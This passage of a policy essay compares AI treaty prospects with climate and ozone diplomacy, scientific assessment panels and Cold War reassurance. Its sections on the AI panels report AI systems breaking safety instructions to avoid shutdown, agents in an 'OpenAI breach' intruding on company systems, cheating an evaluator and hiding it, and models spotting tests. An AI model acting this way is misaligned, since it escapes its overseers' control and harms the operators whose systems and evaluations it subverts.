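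In *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025) repeated the ten-round game in Australia with 240 people. The average chance of avoiding catastrophe was 90% with a known threshold of $120 and 42% with a range of $0 to $240. Some groups that started with the wide range learned halfway through that it had narrowed. Narrowing it to $84–156 didn't help. Narrowing it to $108–132 significantly raised contributions in the later rounds. It also raised the chance of success to 61%, but with only ten groups in each condition, that increase could be due to luck. A further $2 from each player would have made the average group in the narrowest condition completely safe, but only two of the ten groups gave the full $132.

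These groups tolerated a range about three times as wide, relative to its midpoint, as the 145–155 range in the chip game. The point at which cooperation fails therefore depends on the game, so these results don't show how precise the science on climate or AI needs to be. Hurlstone and colleagues also cite evidence that an uncertain threshold produces more cooperation than no threshold at all. Warning governments of a danger may therefore still get them to act, even if they do too little, when nobody knows where the danger begins.

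Talking helped most when players already had good reason to keep their word. In the chip game, proposals rose from about 150 chips to 166 when the threshold became uncertain, while contributions fell by half. Players told Barrett and Dannenberg that they used proposals to get others to give more. Governments similarly set a collective goal in the Paris Agreement that their own pledges don't meet.

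In the version of Dannenberg and colleagues' game where players didn't know the odds, a group's first-round contributions were strongly correlated with what it gave later (0.78), but its first proposals were not significantly correlated with later giving (0.24). The group that gave least, €26, had started with €6, and the one that gave most, €118, had started with €14. This may partly be because generous people give both early and late. But 40% of players in that version said they had given less than they planned because others gave little, so low early contributions probably also reduced later ones.

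Richer communication might work better than typed numbers. *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* reports that players who could express how they felt and what they expected got better results, even in culturally mixed groups. Cooperative players became more willing to persist after a bad start, while committed free riders didn't change. Barrett and Dannenberg note that in other experiments talk has worked best face to face in small groups, and diplomats can meet that way too.

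### When not knowing helps

The political scientist Oran Young argued in 1989 that uncertainty can make international agreements easier. Governments that can't tell how a rule will affect them have a reason to choose one that is fair to everybody. Young called this the *veil of uncertainty*, a term he borrowed from the economists Geoffrey Brennan and James Buchanan.

Suppose a rule would give one of two countries a gain of 10 and the other a loss of 4. If each country thinks it is equally likely to be either one, each expects to gain 3, and both sign. Once they find out which is which, the country that would lose 4 refuses unless the other compensates it. Research that reveals the winner before the talks finish could prevent a deal that both countries had expected to benefit from.

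Young and Barrett can both be right because they describe different kinds of ignorance. Young's negotiators don't know who will gain from a rule, while Barrett's don't know how much everyone must do to be safe. Young's argument works best when all sides are equally ignorant and the rules will last a long time, since today's advantages may not last as long. It fails if one government privately knows that it will win. Barrett's argument works best when each country can cut back a little on its efforts without anyone being able to say that this caused a disaster. Conditions for an agreement would be best if governments knew where the danger begins but not who would gain from the rules.

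Governments don't know where the danger from AI begins, but they have a fair idea of who is ahead. They are less certain about questions such as whose system will cause the first serious accident, which may be one reason why it is easier to agree on a channel for communicating about incidents than on a limit on development.

### Drawing a line for AI

Several proposals for AI treaties would set a visible threshold where no natural one exists. Most base it on training compute, the number of calculations used to train a model. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, reviewed proposals that would start regulating models at thresholds from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations, a 10,000-fold difference. Some add a second threshold, above which only a joint international laboratory could develop models, and a third, above which nobody could. The EU's AI Act and Biden's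 2023 executive order set their thresholds higher than most of these proposals, at 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ operations respectively.

The case for a compute threshold is mostly practical. More compute tends to produce more capable models, and it requires chips that come from a few suppliers and that inspectors can count. Supporters such as Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler present the threshold as an initial filter that picks out the models that need closer examination.

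Critics answer that nothing in particular happens at 10²⁵ operations. The AI researcher Sara Hooker, whose objections Scholefield and colleagues summarise, argues that compute is an unreliable guide to risk because its link to ability is an observed pattern rather than a law of nature. The threshold also goes out of date. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* notes that models would keep improving under a fixed cap because developers would find better data and algorithms. Heim and Koessler think regulators may need to revise thresholds as often as every couple of months, much more often than governments usually amend treaties.

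Thresholds based on what a model can do would reflect the danger more directly but be harder to check. Small changes in how testers word their questions can change a model's score. Scholefield and colleagues also report Luca Righetti's argument that a model that fails a test of dangerous knowledge is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes isn't necessarily dangerous, since answering biology questions is very different from helping an amateur build a weapon. Righetti suggests designing tests around the results that would convince policymakers, such as those from a controlled trial of whether AI helps non-experts with the task. This could narrow the disagreement about one kind of misuse, but it would help less with loss of control, which is harder to reproduce in a trial.

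An agreed compute limit can be useful even if it is arbitrary, because it would give governments a shared definition of cheating. A speed limit of 50 kilometres an hour is also arbitrary, but everyone can tell when a driver breaks it.

But a limit chosen by negotiators wouldn't deter states the way Barrett's known threshold does, because crossing it wouldn't necessarily bring disaster. A state that trained a model slightly above the limit would probably suffer nothing, so it would still have an incentive to cheat. An AI limit would therefore need a penalty that countries impose themselves. Barrett recommends this approach for climate change, and countries used it in the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, which restricted trade with countries that stayed out.

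### Why an AI race is a different game

Players in the threshold experiments pay into a common fund, and none of them gains from doing better than the others, whereas states in the race models may want to win. If the chip game offered a €20 prize to any player who gave less than everyone else, a player could gain by keeping back one chip even with a known threshold of 150, because the prize would exceed the €15 loss. By leaving out this incentive to win, the experiments probably make cooperation on AI look easier than it is.

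Cooperation on AI may look harder than cooperation on climate change in one respect. When one country cuts its emissions too little, others can make up the difference, which tempts each country to leave the work to the rest. Other countries can't make up for a state that builds an uncontrollable AI, so a single defector is more dangerous. But for the same reason, a government that fears such a system can't expect its rivals' caution to protect it from its own mistakes.

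## Scientific assessments shared between governments

Governments that don't know at what point AI becomes dangerous could ask scientists from many countries to investigate together. Governments have done this for the ozone layer and the climate, with very different results. They agreed to phase out the main ozone-destroying chemicals 16 years after chemists first warned about them. Climate scientists have been writing joint assessments for governments since 1990, but global emissions are far higher now than they were that year.

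### Experts or interests?

In *Epistemic Communities and International Policy Coordination* (1992), the political scientist Peter Haas offered an explanation of how experts can change what governments want. An *epistemic community* is a network of experts from several countries who share a view of a problem's causes and remedies and have access to governments. Haas's stricter definition also requires members to share values and standards of evidence.

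In Haas's account, officials who face a new technical problem often can't tell what would be good for their own country. A trade ministry, for example, doesn't know whether to support a ban on a chemical until someone estimates how many cancers it causes. Officials therefore ask experts, whose answer decides which policies look sensible. Some experts then take jobs in ministries and agencies, where their view becomes routine policy. If experts in several countries give the same answer, their governments start to want similar things without persuading each other. If the experts disagree, he expects governments to go back to ordinary bargaining. Another article in the same journal issue applied this idea to the experts behind the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty.

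Detlef Sprinz and Tapani Vaahtoranta gave experts a much smaller role in *The Interest-Based Explanation of International Environmental Policy* (1994). They argued that a state's support for an agreement depends on how badly the pollution hurts it and how much it would cost to cut. This gives four kinds of state:

| | Low cost of cutting pollution | High cost of cutting pollution |
|---|---|---|
| **Low vulnerability** | Bystander | Dragger |
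| **High vulnerability** | Pusher | Intermediate |

Sprinz and Vaahtoranta tested the scheme on the 1987 Montreal Protocol on ozone and a 1985 agreement to cut sulphur emissions by 30%. The scheme matched most countries' positions. Britain, for example, would have had to pay a lot to clean up its coal plants, while the wind carried much of their sulphur to Scandinavia. Britain refused to sign the sulphur agreement, and Norway and Sweden were among the countries pushing for it.

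The two explanations are hard to separate. People can't feel the ozone layer getting thinner, so a government knows how vulnerable it is only because scientists have told it. New evidence alone can therefore turn a country from a bystander into a pusher.

### The ozone layer, 1974 to 1990

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in spray cans, refrigerators and foam, drift up to the stratosphere and release chlorine that destroys ozone. The ozone layer blocks ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978, before anyone had observed damage to the ozone layer.

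The US National Academy of Sciences then lowered its forecast of eventual ozone loss from about 16% in 1979 to only 2–4% in 1984, which did not help supporters of a treaty. In March 1985, when the forecast was near its lowest, 20 countries signed the Vienna Convention, which committed them to research and cooperation but set no limits on CFCs.

Two months later, Joseph Farman and two colleagues from the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone above their station had fallen by about 40% since the 1960s. No model had predicted this ozone hole, and at first scientists couldn't agree on its cause.

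A joint assessment followed in 1986, for which NASA, two UN agencies and several other bodies brought together about 150 scientists from 11 countries. The scientists didn't explain the ozone hole, but they concluded that the ozone layer would lose about 9% of its ozone by the second half of the twenty-first century if CFC emissions stayed at their 1980 rate. Edward Parson argues in *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003) that the joint authorship mattered more than any new finding. Each government had previously been able to quote its own national assessment, but after 1986 negotiators looked unserious if they contradicted the single authoritative account.

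In September 1987, 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol, which required them to freeze their use of CFCs and then halve it by the end of the century. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, later insisted that the ozone hole had played no part in the bargaining because it was still unexplained. Karen Litfin, who studied the talks in *Ozone Discourses* (1994), doubts this and thinks the hole made officials more willing to act before they had proof. Two weeks after the signing, researchers who had flown aircraft through the hole announced strong evidence that chlorine from CFCs was the cause. In London in June 1990, governments agreed to end CFC production by 2000 and set up a fund to help poorer countries comply.

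### What the science did and what substitutes did

Commercial interests explain much of this. In the early talks, each side proposed controls that would require the other to change. The United States and its allies wanted a ban on CFC sprays, which most of them already had. The European Community wanted a cap on production capacity like its existing one, which left its factories room to grow.

American industry changed its position in 1986, when DuPont, the largest producer, endorsed international limits. CFCs brought in only about 2% of DuPont's revenue. The company had shelved its research on substitutes several years earlier because they would cost more than CFCs, but it thought it could have some ready in about five years if regulation created a market for them. A treaty would also impose the same costs on its foreign competitors.

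But DuPont's interests can't explain the timing of its decision to stop making CFCs. On 4 March 1988, its chairman turned down a request from three US senators to stop, saying the evidence didn't justify it. On 15 March, an international panel of more than 100 scientists reported that ozone had also thinned over the northern hemisphere, where most of DuPont's customers lived. Nine days later, DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs, although substitutes can't have become much cheaper since its refusal three weeks earlier.

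Britain is a similar case. It resisted deep cuts in CFCs in 1987, but in March 1989 Margaret Thatcher hosted a conference in London on saving the ozone layer. Her government had better evidence by then, although the British were no more prone to skin cancer than before, and ICI, the country's main CFC producer, was working on substitutes.

Most likely, the science determined when governments acted and how far they went, while the prospect of substitutes made action cheap enough to accept. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated in 1988 that the Montreal Protocol would cost the United States about $21 billion and bring it benefits of about $3.6 trillion, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. Even if no other country had cut CFCs, the United States would have gained about $1.4 trillion by doing so, more than 60 times the cost. In the terms that Roussel and colleagues use for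 AI, the United States was in Safe Harmony, where a state holds back whatever its rivals do. An ozone treaty was therefore much easier to agree on than a limit on AI would be if states are in a trust game or a prisoner's dilemma.

### The climate panel

Governments created the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) in 1988, partly to give themselves, as well as independent scientists, a say in how the evidence reached the public. Governments and observer organisations nominate authors, and a bureau elected by the governments chooses among the nominees for expertise and geographical balance. For the sixth assessment, the bureau chose 721 people from 2,858 nominees. The authors review published research rather than doing their own, and respond to tens of thousands of comments from experts and governments.

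In the last step, which is unusual, government delegates approve the summary for policymakers line by line. They have to reach consensus, and the authors are in the room and can reject wording that the underlying chapters don't support. In Madrid in 1995, Saudi and Kuwaiti delegates spent days trying to weaken the finding that people were changing the climate. The delegates eventually approved wording that the evidence "suggests a discernible human influence". In Berlin in 2014, governments removed figures that grouped countries' emissions by income, because the figures could have affected who would have to pay for cuts.

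In return, an official who approved a sentence in a report can't easily call it foreign propaganda in the next round of talks. But governments can still distance themselves from assessments they approved. In October 2018 governments approved the IPCC's report on 1.5°C of warming, and two months later the United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait stopped a UN conference from "welcoming" it. In January 2026, Trump ordered the United States to leave the IPCC.

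The process is also slow. The sixth assessment took from 2015 to 2023. Its chapters on physical science covered research accepted by January 2021, so this evidence was more than two years old when governments approved the final synthesis.

The IPCC also has not located a danger threshold of the kind that Barrett's theory requires. In 1990, it estimated that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the planet by 1.5–4.5°C. It gave the same range in 2013 and narrowed the likely range to 2.5–4°C only in 2021.

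Wide agreement on the science hasn't produced adequate cuts in emissions. Carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels rose by more than 60% between 1990 and 2024. The UN Environment Programme estimated in 2025 that existing policies would lead to about 2.8°C of warming this century, well above the limits in the Paris Agreement. The equivalent estimate ten years earlier was between 3 and 3.5°C, and emissions might have been higher without the IPCC. But much of the fall in projected warming came from solar panels and batteries becoming cheap. Governments did more once they had alternatives to fossil fuels, as they had done once there were substitutes for CFCs.

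This counts against a strong version of Haas's theory, since climate scientists are at least as united as ozone scientists were. It fits Sprinz and Vaahtoranta's account better, because abatement costs are high almost everywhere, and some of the most vulnerable countries emit very little and have little to bargain with.

### The International AI Safety Report

The governments that met at Bletchley Park in 2023 asked for a shared assessment of the most capable AI systems. Stephen Clare, one of its lead writers, told China Daily that governments had many questions about AI and little consensus on the technical facts. Britain provides the secretariat, and the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs the assessment. The first full edition came out in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. Shorter updates appear between editions, such as *Second Key Update* (Bengio, 2025), which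 covers technical safeguards and risk management.

Governments have much less control over this report than over the IPCC's. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated people to an advisory panel for the 2026 edition, but the panel gave only technical feedback, and an independent writing team had full discretion over the text. The report makes no policy recommendations and, according to its disclaimer, doesn't necessarily represent the views of any government that supported it.

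The 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* found that experts disagreed about how likely people are to lose control of AI, and how soon. Scholefield and colleagues point out that, according to this edition, some experts think the result could be "the marginalization or extinction of humanity". The evidence in *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) was more worrying in several respects. Models had become better at telling a test from real use, so testers might miss dangerous abilities before release. Several companies had added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they couldn't rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. There was also more evidence of criminals and state-linked groups using AI in real cyberattacks.

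China nominated an adviser for the 2026 edition, and two scientists from Tsinghua University were among its senior advisers. The United States had backed the 2025 edition, but Bengio confirmed that it declined to back the 2026 one. American support fell while the evidence of danger grew, the opposite of what one would expect if shared science were shaping American policy. The change of administration is a simpler explanation, since almost all the work on the 2025 edition took place under Biden.

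Even governments that support the report draw different lessons from it. In forewords to the 2026 edition, British minister Kanishka Narayan presented shared understanding as a way to build trust so that people adopt AI and prosper, while Indian minister Ashwini Vaishnaw tied safety to inclusion and fair access to computing power and data. These points are reasonable, but they are not about the emerging risks that the report covers.

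### The UN's scientific panel

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI by consensus in August 2025. The Secretary-General chose its 40 members from more than 2,600 applicants, and the Assembly appointed them. No country can have more than two members, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*. Members serve in a personal capacity and must disclose conflicts of interest, and their findings do not need approval from the UN or its member states. They can describe policy options but not recommend any.

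The consensus had gone by February 2026, when the Assembly voted on the panel's members. It approved them by 117 votes to 2, with China and Russia in favour and the United States and Paraguay against, according to Euronews' *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm* (2026). The American delegate, Lauren Lovelace, called the panel "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", Euronews reported. The panel still includes two American and two Chinese members. The first members' terms run until February 2029, Minkara notes, so nearly all of their time on the panel will fall under the US administration that voted against appointing them.

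China's vote may not reflect much concern about AI risk, since the panel can't impose anything on Chinese companies and China already wants the UN to be the main forum for AI. The vote also doesn't fit Sprinz and Vaahtoranta's scheme well. Losing control of AI would hurt every country, so states' positions should differ mainly because of how much they would lose by limiting AI development, and both the United States and China would lose a lot. This could explain why the United States opposed the panel, but explaining why China didn't would require another factor, such as its wish for influence at the UN.

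The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published a preliminary report on 1 July 2026, less than four months after its first meeting, and plans a full one for 2027. The preliminary report covers far more topics than the Safety Report, including farming, schools, jobs and human rights. The panel (2026) found that reliable methods for controlling highly autonomous systems don't exist, and that AI systems in laboratories had broken safety instructions to avoid being shut down. It also concluded that AI is making it easier to develop biological weapons, but couldn't say how large the danger is.

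The resolution that created the panel limits it to civilian matters, so it can't study military AI. Trump and Xi came closest to a shared position on that subject in Shenzhen, but no international scientific body has a mandate to tell them, for instance, how reliable AI would be in a nuclear command system.

| | Climate panel | International AI Safety Report | UN AI panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Created by** | Two UN agencies, 1988 | Governments at Bletchley Park, 2023 | UN General Assembly, 2025 |
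| **Governments' role in the text** | Approve the summary line by line | Nominate advisers, who comment | None |
| **Full assessments** | Every five to eight years | Yearly | Yearly, starting in 2027 |
| **United States** | Ordered to leave in 2026 | Backed the 2025 edition but not the 2026 one | Voted against the members; two Americans serve |
| **China** | Takes part | Takes part | Voted for the members; two Chinese serve |

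The two AI assessments are less independent of each other than they look. Bengio chairs one and co-chairs the other, two more members of the UN panel were senior advisers to the 2026 Safety Report, and the panel cites that report as evidence. Bengio also signed the 2023 call for a pause and the 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence. This fits Haas's account, which expects members of an epistemic community to want a particular policy. But it gives a government that already suspects scientists of campaigning an easy reason to ignore both assessments, especially since that government hasn't approved either one line by line.

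### Evidence that companies hold

Farman's team could measure ozone above Antarctica without DuPont's permission, but AI scientists depend on a few companies for access to the systems they most need to study. The UN panel's members wrote that government experts mainly see "the testing data that developers choose to share", and that the companies being evaluated largely design the safety tests themselves.

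When the panel published its report on 1 July 2026, its main evidence that AI would break safety rules came from laboratories. In the OpenAI breach, which took place between May and July, AI agents broke into parts of the systems of OpenAI and of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They also cheated an evaluator and tried to conceal it. Some of this was probably happening without the panel's knowledge while it finished the report.

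The panel responded quickly, releasing a brief on 21 September, in time for the annual gathering of world leaders in New York. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* drew on the two companies' disclosures and an investigation by METR, an independent research organisation that tests AI models. The members' immediate conclusion was that OpenAI had neglected basic cybersecurity. According to the United Nations' *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), they were more concerned that current training methods can give agents goals of their own. They also argued that no single company or country sees enough incidents to spot every pattern, which is a good reason to share reports of them. But the panel has no power to demand such reports, and it could examine this case so closely because the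 companies had disclosed it.

### Disagreement among experts

By 1988, few scientists doubted how ozone was being depleted, though they still disagreed about the numbers. AI researchers disagree about whether the worst outcome is even possible, and those who think it is differ widely on how likely it is. Roussel and colleagues note that median forecasts of human extinction from AI are often around 5%, while an estimate from one earlier survey was a 31% chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome. They warn that such estimates are very uncertain. By Haas's reasoning, experts this divided shouldn't have much power to change what governments want.

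Both AI assessments deal with disagreement by describing it. The UN panel asks its members for "broad consensus" and doesn't expect each of them to endorse every point. This lets 40 people from very different fields publish something, but a minister can't easily tell which findings nearly all of them accept. In IPCC reports, such terms have fixed meanings, and "likely" means a probability of at least 66%. The panel's September brief gives no probability or date for a severe loss of control. That is honest, since nobody has good grounds for one, but it means a government can accept every sentence of the brief and still believe the risk is tiny.

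The 2026 Safety Report includes scenarios and forecasts from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and the Forecasting Research Institute to show policymakers a range of possible futures. Governments can later check the forecasts against what happened, which helps them learn whom to trust.

### Findings that date within months

Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour. In November, METR reported that public models could handle tasks of up to 27 hours. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because METR only requires a model to succeed half the time. Even so, a minister who relied on the February report in November would have badly underestimated what AI could do.

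The UN panel cites research finding that the length of tasks leading AI systems can complete doubled every four to seven months. At that pace, a two-year delay, similar to the one in the IPCC's last synthesis, would mean describing systems that can handle tasks only 1/64 to 1/11 as long as current systems can. Governments that approved a full AI assessment line by line would therefore be jointly endorsing a description of obsolete systems. They might do better to approve only a page or two of findings that change slowly, such as whether any known method can guarantee control of a highly capable agent, and leave the rest to the scientists.

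Both assessments describe a version of the *evidence dilemma*. Governments may lock in rules that don't work if they act early, or act too late if they wait for clear evidence. The ozone negotiators faced the same dilemma in 1987, when they agreed to halve CFC use before they knew what had caused the ozone hole. They could accept the risk of being wrong because the cuts were cheap and the protocol required regular reviews of the science.

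Those reviews included panels of engineers, many of them from industry, who reported which uses of CFCs companies could replace and how soon. Parson thinks these panels did much to speed up the later cuts, because they kept finding that replacement was easier than companies had claimed. An AI counterpart would assess which safeguards work and how much performance developers lose by using them. The Safety Report's second update of 2025 was a start, but the UN panel found only limited evidence on whether rules for AI work in practice. If researchers could show that controllable systems perform nearly as well as uncontrollable ones, governments would have much less to give up by requiring controllability.

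## What each government believes about its rival

Even if American and Chinese officials accepted every finding of the UN's scientific panel, neither government would know what the other planned to do about the danger. As the models of an AI race showed, two states that both fear the danger will still race if each wrongly thinks the other is less afraid. A government may also suspect that its rival shares its fear but intends to win the race anyway.

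### The security dilemma

*Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) explains how states that want only to be safe can threaten each other. Before the First World War, Britain needed a strong navy to protect its shipping. When Germany built a large fleet, the British foreign secretary, Edward Grey, complained that it could enable the German army to conquer Britain, while no British naval victory would bring Britain closer to Berlin. Jervis thinks Grey was half right, because the German fleet was aimed at Britain, but the British often forgot that their own navy could seize Germany's colonies and stop its trade.

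In an earlier book, *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), Jervis explained why such mistakes last. Leaders know they mean no harm and assume others know it too, so when a rival arms itself, they conclude it must be planning an attack. They also interpret new evidence to fit what they already believe, which can make a concession look like a trick. Sometimes they don't consider restraint. Jervis quoted a British army memo from 1903 that compared what would happen if Britain, Russia or both built railways near the border of Persia and Afghanistan, but left out the possibility that neither would.

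Jervis thought the dilemma was worst when a state would lose a great deal if it held back and its rival didn't. A state that can survive being cheated can wait to see what its rival does. Opponents of a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb thought the United States was in that position, while supporters thought a Soviet lead would almost certainly be catastrophic.

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes a "dominance doctrine", which holds that the first state to build superintelligence could easily disarm all the others. James Fearon, a contributor to Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), doubts this. He argues that a nuclear power could protect its weapons with decoys and unpredictable movements, and that an attacker could never properly test its plan. If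 he is right, a nuclear-armed government whose rival cheated on an AI agreement would still have its deterrent, so it could take more risks to reach one. But Karl Mueller, another contributor, points out that leaders act on what they believe, and that a false belief that a disarming attack is coming could still start a war.

A government also can't easily tell whether it is in a security dilemma. As Jervis (2001) noted in *Was the Cold War a Security Dilemma?*, the same hostile act can come from fear or from ambition. Concessions can calm a frightened rival, but an aggressive one will take advantage of them.

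### How large a signal has to be

Promises don't solve this problem, because an aggressive state can make them just as easily. In *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000), the political scientist Andrew Kydd modeled when actions can solve it. His model has two states, each either benign or hostile. A benign state prefers joint restraint to exploiting its rival, as in the trust game, while a hostile state prefers to exploit its rival, as in the prisoner's dilemma. Each state knows its own type but not the other's. The states choose between restraint and competition twice, and each sees the other's first choice before making its second.

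Benign and hostile states take the same risk by showing restraint in the first round, but only a hostile state also gives up a chance to exploit its rival. A hostile state may still show restraint if little is at stake, in order to win its rival's trust and exploit that trust later. A convincing first step therefore has to be large enough that a hostile state wouldn't fake it and small enough that a benign state would risk it.

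Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, tested the model with real money. In the second round, a benign player earned $1 if both players held back, $0.67 for competing against someone who held back, $0.33 if both competed, and nothing for holding back while the other competed. For hostile players, the first two payoffs were swapped. First-round payoffs were a multiple of these.

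Suppose each player thinks the other has a one-in-three chance of being benign, and benign players trust anyone who held back in the first round. If the stakes in the first round are a fifth of those in the second, a hostile player earns 60 cents on average by faking restraint and 44 cents by competing from the start, so restraint is only weak evidence that a player is benign. If the stakes are equal, faking earns 78 cents and competing earns 89 cents, so only benign players hold back and they can recognise each other.

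More generally, if *t* is the chance that the other side is benign, and is below one half, these payoffs imply that a convincing first step has to be between 2*t* and 2*t*/(1 − 2*t*) times as large as the later stakes:

| Chance that the other side is benign | Smallest step a hostile state wouldn't fake | Largest step a benign state would risk |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% of later stakes | 25% |
| 20% | 40% | 67% |
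| 33% | 67% | 200% |

A smaller step is enough when trust is low, because a hostile state is less likely to find anyone it can exploit later and so has less reason to pretend to be benign. Kydd concluded that benign states can always find a step of the right size, however little they trust each other. But when trust is very low, the range of sizes that work is narrow, and governments can't measure the stakes or each other's trust precisely enough to be sure of choosing a step within it.

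The 321 participants, mostly students at Purdue University, behaved only partly as the model predicts. Benign players accounted for less than 60% of first-round restraint at the lowest stakes and nearly 85% at the highest. Pairs of benign players were most likely to end up cooperating when the first-round stakes were moderate. But even at those stakes, 60–80% of benign pairs failed to cooperate when the chance of a benign partner was one in three. Diplomats might do better than these participants, who couldn't talk to each other, but the result suggests that distrust is harder to overcome than Kydd thought.

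### The Baruch Plan

On 14 June 1946 the American financier Bernard Baruch presented the UN Atomic Energy Commission with a plan to put dangerous nuclear work under an international authority. The United States would give up its bombs only once the controls were working. The American report behind his plan had relied on openness and cooperation for enforcement, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory. Baruch added punishments that no country could veto. Five days later, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that governments ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones before setting up controls.

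Each government could see what the other would gain from the plan it proposed. Baruch's plan would have sent inspectors into the Soviet Union while only the United States had bombs. The Carnegie Endowment (2005) notes that this might have preserved the American advantage, at least for a while. The United States, under Gromyko's plan, would have disarmed before anyone could check on other countries. The United States was also bringing its soldiers home from Europe and feared the Soviet troops there, according to OSTI's *international control*, part of a US Department of Energy history. In July, during the talks, the United States tested two atomic bombs at Bikini Atoll, and *Pravda* complained that this made American talk of disarmament hard to believe. The commission approved Baruch's plan in December, but the Soviet Union abstained and the plan soon failed.

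The Baruch Plan failed even though the American and Soviet governments read each other fairly accurately. Stalin had begun a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945. Gromyko said four decades later that Stalin would never have given up the bomb and knew that Truman wouldn't either, according to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*. Some prominent officials in Washington wanted to keep the American monopoly, including Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project and thought the Soviet Union might need 20 years to catch up, when it actually needed three. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) concludes that radical plans to control a dangerous technology can attract broad support that is "tenuous and cynical".

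In Kydd's terms, each plan required the other side to risk nearly everything in the first step. The United States could have started with something smaller, such as cancelling the Bikini tests. Jervis doubts that any reasonable gesture would have been enough, because Stalin couldn't have felt safe in a world where only capitalists knew how to build the bomb. Stalin seems to have feared the American monopoly more than the bomb itself, and he could end that monopoly by building his own. Governments that fear a rival's AI more than AI itself have a similar reason to race.

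### Gorbachev's concessions

Mikhail Gorbachev became Soviet leader in March 1985, and in August he stopped nuclear tests without waiting for the United States to do the same. The Reagan administration dismissed this as propaganda. The Soviet Union had just finished a series of tests, so even a hostile leader could have paused testing then without giving up much.

Gorbachev's later steps were harder to fake. In 1986 he let American scientists install seismometers near the main Soviet test site, and his government agreed to foreign inspections of military activities on Soviet territory that it could not refuse. In February 1987 he stopped demanding limits on Reagan's missile defence programme as a condition of a deal on intermediate-range missiles. The treaty he and Reagan signed that December required the Soviet Union to destroy about 1,850 missiles, more than twice as many as the United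 States. It also allowed American inspectors to be stationed outside a Soviet missile factory for up to 13 years.

Agreeing to inspections is a good signal because inspections do the most harm to a state with something to hide, though they have drawbacks for every state. When the Soviet Union accepted far-reaching inspections in 1987, American intelligence agencies and arms manufacturers worried about Soviet inspectors visiting their own sites, and the United States reduced its demands.

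Gassert, Geiger and Wentker call the treaty a decisive step towards the end of the Cold War, but it didn't end distrust of Gorbachev in Washington. Reagan, who had wanted talks before Gorbachev came to power, said in Moscow in 1988 that his "evil empire" remark belonged to another era. In January 1989 the next national security adviser, Brent Scowcroft, still suspected that Gorbachev wanted to make trouble among the Western allies. Kydd attributes much of the change in American beliefs to larger steps, including the Soviet withdrawals from Afghanistan and Eastern Europe. *Getting Your Message Across*, a dissertation on nine Soviet attempts at reassurance, argues that a signal is convincing when leaders risk their own political positions by sending it.

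Other scholars doubt that reassurance was decisive. The political scientists Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth argued in 2001 that the Soviet Union retreated because its economy was falling behind and couldn't support its military burden. Supporters of Reagan's approach give more credit to pressure, since he proposed eliminating this kind of missile in 1981 and Moscow accepted only after new American missiles reached Europe. If either account is right, Gorbachev's concessions were evidence of weakness, not of peaceful intentions, and a stronger Soviet Union might have taken them back.

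Soviet weakness probably explains why Gorbachev wanted a deal, but it doesn't explain the deal's terms very well. The Soviet Union had already paid for the missiles it destroyed, and letting in American inspectors saved no money. Its economy had also been in trouble under earlier leaders, who refused such inspections. Jervis thinks the Cold War could end only after Gorbachev stopped seeing world politics as a class struggle. Costly signals were useful then because Americans had a real change to discover. If Stalin had been willing to send the same signals, they would have been misleading.

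### What Washington and Beijing suspect

American sceptics think China talks about AI safety to slow the United States down and to win influence abroad. They can point out that Beijing suspended nuclear arms control talks in July 2024 to protest against American arms sales to Taiwan, as if such talks were a favour to Washington. According to Sullivan (2026), in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, the 2024 statement that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons also took more than a year to negotiate, although hardly any reasonable person would disagree with it. Even Xiao (2026), who works at a Tsinghua University research centre, admits in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* that Beijing hadn't published a clear agenda for the renewed AI talks.

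China's concern may still be sincere. Sullivan says Chinese officials distrust American proposals to reduce risk, and that agreeing would also have separated China from Russia, which opposed similar language elsewhere. Xi devoted one of the four parts of a July 2026 speech to AI safety, and the heads of the Chinese AI companies DeepSeek and Z.ai have discussed safety testing in public, Xiao notes. Public statements take little effort, so Shanghai AI Lab's tests for extreme risks are better evidence that at least some Chinese institutions take the danger seriously.

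Many in China suspect that American talk of AI risk is a form of containment, and they have good evidence that the United States wants to stay ahead. In September 2022, Sullivan said that the country had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in certain technologies. Three weeks later, Washington imposed broad controls on chip exports to China. In his 2026 article, Sullivan recalls working to preserve the American lead in AI and calls for talks about AI's dangers. He sees no contradiction, but a Chinese official could reasonably wonder whether the talks were meant to protect the lead.

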